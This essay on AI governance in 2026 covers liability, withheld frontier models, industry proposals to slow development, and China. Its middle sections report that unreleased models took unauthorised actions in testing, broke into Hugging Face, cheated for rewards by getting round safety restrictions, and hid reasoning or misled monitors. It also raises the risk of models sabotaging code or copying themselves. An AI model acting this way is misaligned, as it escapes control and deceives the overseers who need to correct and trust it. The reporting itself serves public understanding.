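Legal liability gives companies a financial reason to be careful. Amodei wants developers to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with every AI law. He doesn't think liability is enough, and thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees because it still gives companies the wrong incentives. A company can lose no more than it owns, for example, so a disaster costing several times its value is no worse for its shareholders than one that just bankrupts it. Victims would also have to trace the harm to a particular model, which is hard when attackers run open weights on their own machines.

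Staff have a more immediate influence, because a company can't easily replace its best researchers. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and urged colleagues to rethink their work. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he considered Anthropic and OpenAI irresponsible. He wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives express more fear in private than in public. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed. Within days, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He may have planned to do so anyway, but the resignation made it harder for Anthropic to stay silent.

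Amodei also says a good reputation can spread safe practices through hiring. When new recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and thezvi points out that candidates may cite such a practice mainly to seem a good fit for Anthropic. There is one clear public example. When Amodei promised outside evaluators employee-like access, Sam Altman responded that OpenAI would do the same. But a company gives up much less by copying a rival's inspection policy than by copying a delay, and neither company has yet shown that it would give up a large share of its market for safety.

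### Withheld models at work

A company may still use a model internally while withholding it from the public. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's account of Amodei's November essay, and Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily even though the company didn't plan to release it. If such models double the pace of research, a company that withholds one for four months makes as much progress in that time as it would have made in eight months at the old pace, while outsiders still use older models. In that case, withholding delays the public's access to a dangerous ability without delaying the company's progress towards the next one.

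Unreleased models have also misbehaved. In mid-August, Anthropic said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Two weeks later, it disclosed that it had already paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents in which its models took unauthorised actions. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that one of the incidents involved Mythos 5. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) adds that Anthropic had also suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models. Keeping these models from customers didn't prevent the incidents, because they happened during testing.

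On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about what to do with their strongest models. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* summarises the report, which drew on more than two dozen sources. The sources described unreleased models that had become difficult, and at times impossible, to control in tests. Some staff wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only, some wanted to stop training new ones, and others believed the companies could fix the problems.

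The sources said that in reinforcement learning, more capable models get better at earning rewards by cheating, which can include getting around safety restrictions. They also said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. According to Yeni Şafak, some employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. Most of the sources were anonymous, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter, so we can't tell from the article how widespread these views are. But the technical claims are credible because the companies themselves have reported models breaking out of tests and evading monitors.

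An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company was prepared to delay or withhold models despite the expense, but also that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". This is true of dangers from the model itself, because a model with access to a company's code and research could sabotage them or copy itself elsewhere without being released. The statement also suits a company that wants to sell its models, because it weakens the case for keeping them internal. Keeping a model internal would still reduce misuse by outsiders, and the company could also strictly limit what its own staff let the model do. Business Today mentions a compromise in which customers would use the models through scientific, mathematical and business applications, without access to their full capabilities.

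Two months earlier, Mark Zuckerberg had called it "quite dangerous" to train stronger models without releasing them, but for a different reason. In the same interview, which The Next Web describes, he said he worried much more about a few laboratories or people controlling something so capable. He didn't name any companies, though the interviewer's next question mentioned Anthropic and OpenAI.

Zuckerberg and Anthropic's spokesperson agree that an unreleased model can be dangerous, but for different reasons. Releasing a model gives more people its benefits and lets outsiders discover its faults, which addresses some of Zuckerberg's concern. But release does not correct a model that deceives its monitors, and it puts that model in many more places. Keeping a faulty model internal limits its spread but concentrates power. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* calls deciding who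 gets access to frontier models a new form of power, and questions whether having governments force companies to sell to competitors would be an obvious improvement. Outside inspection of internal models would help with both concerns, whether or not the company releases them.

### Proposals for joint limits

If each developer is reluctant to wait because its rivals might not, an agreement between them could make waiting the better choice for all. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed slowing the improvement of AI models without halting training, because AI had started to speed up its own development and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over large parts of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

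He also explained why he hadn't supported a pause in 2023. The models of that time couldn't act coherently or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study. Researchers can learn much more from current models, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. That is a good argument for slowing down, but it also implies that a delay helps only if companies spend it on safety research rather than on preparing the next advance.

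OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes that developers agree not to go below a certain pretraining loss until they reach a milestone in monitoring AI behaviour, such as finding a replacement for reading models' written reasoning. In his November essay, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which developers couldn't use a much more capable new model to build the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself.

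| Proposal | What it would require | Who would verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside each company | Employee-like access, promised by Anthropic and OpenAI | Outside groups such as METR |
| Common limits on loss | A comparable measure, an agreed limit and a defined safety milestone | Nobody named |
| A wait before new models help build their successors | A law that applies to every frontier developer | Regulators, who could extend the wait |
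| Limits on abilities that outpace safety | Thresholds set by a qualified public agency | Government agencies or licensed testers |
| An agreement with China | Commitments from both governments | Nobody named |

The other proposals depend most on the evaluators, because a company won't slow down for long if it can't tell whether its rivals are cheating. Six METR researchers have had access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Like OpenAI's assessors, they have less access than promised, which thezvi attributes partly to the companies wanting to protect trade secrets. Evaluators can't stop a company that breaks its promises. Amodei's proposed law would let regulators block releases, training runs and internal use, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, but he doesn't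 suggest specific thresholds.

Loss would be hard to use as a common limit. Companies train on different data and split text into tokens differently, and Microsoft's AI chief says their scores aren't directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI's proposal doesn't set an initial limit or a date, and no other leading developer has published comparable figures, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. A developer could also stop pretraining at the limit and keep improving its model through reinforcement learning, which is how o3 became far more capable than GPT-4o at almost the same loss. Under a binding limit, developers would also have an incentive to make their models predict the test text badly, for example by leaving similar text out of the training data. OpenAI proposes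 using loss together with other measurements, which is sensible because a limit on loss alone would be easy to get around.

The waiting period addresses internal use more directly. If a company takes 150 days to build each new generation, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most 9%, and a 90-day wait by at most 60%. The actual effect would be smaller because researchers could keep working with the previous model. Someone would also have to check what the new model was doing inside the company, since safety and capability research often use the same methods.

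Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who heads xAI, supported Amodei's call but suggested that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. An agreement to withhold would be much easier to verify than one to slow research, because anyone can see whether a company has released a model. But companies could still use the new capabilities internally, which could widen the gap between them and everyone else.

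### Whether delay helps China

The most common objection to joint limits is that Chinese developers would keep going. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead. A six-week delay would use up about a quarter of a six-month lead. American companies would lose that entire lead if they worked at half speed for a year while Chinese companies continued at full speed. President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Trump could veto a law that required one.

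This arithmetic assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress, but an American company that delays a release also delays some of the help its competitors get from training on the model's answers. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that Amodei wants to protect the lead by other means, including tighter controls on chip exports, better security against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that a slowdown would be manageable. The objection applies most to a long slowdown by American companies alone and much less to a delay of weeks.

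The same measures make an agreement with China harder to reach. The Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. A government that believes this has little reason to admit inspectors, and Amodei acknowledges that verifying compliance would be difficult. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Each side could use it to warn the other of an accident, but not to confirm that the other had slowed its training.
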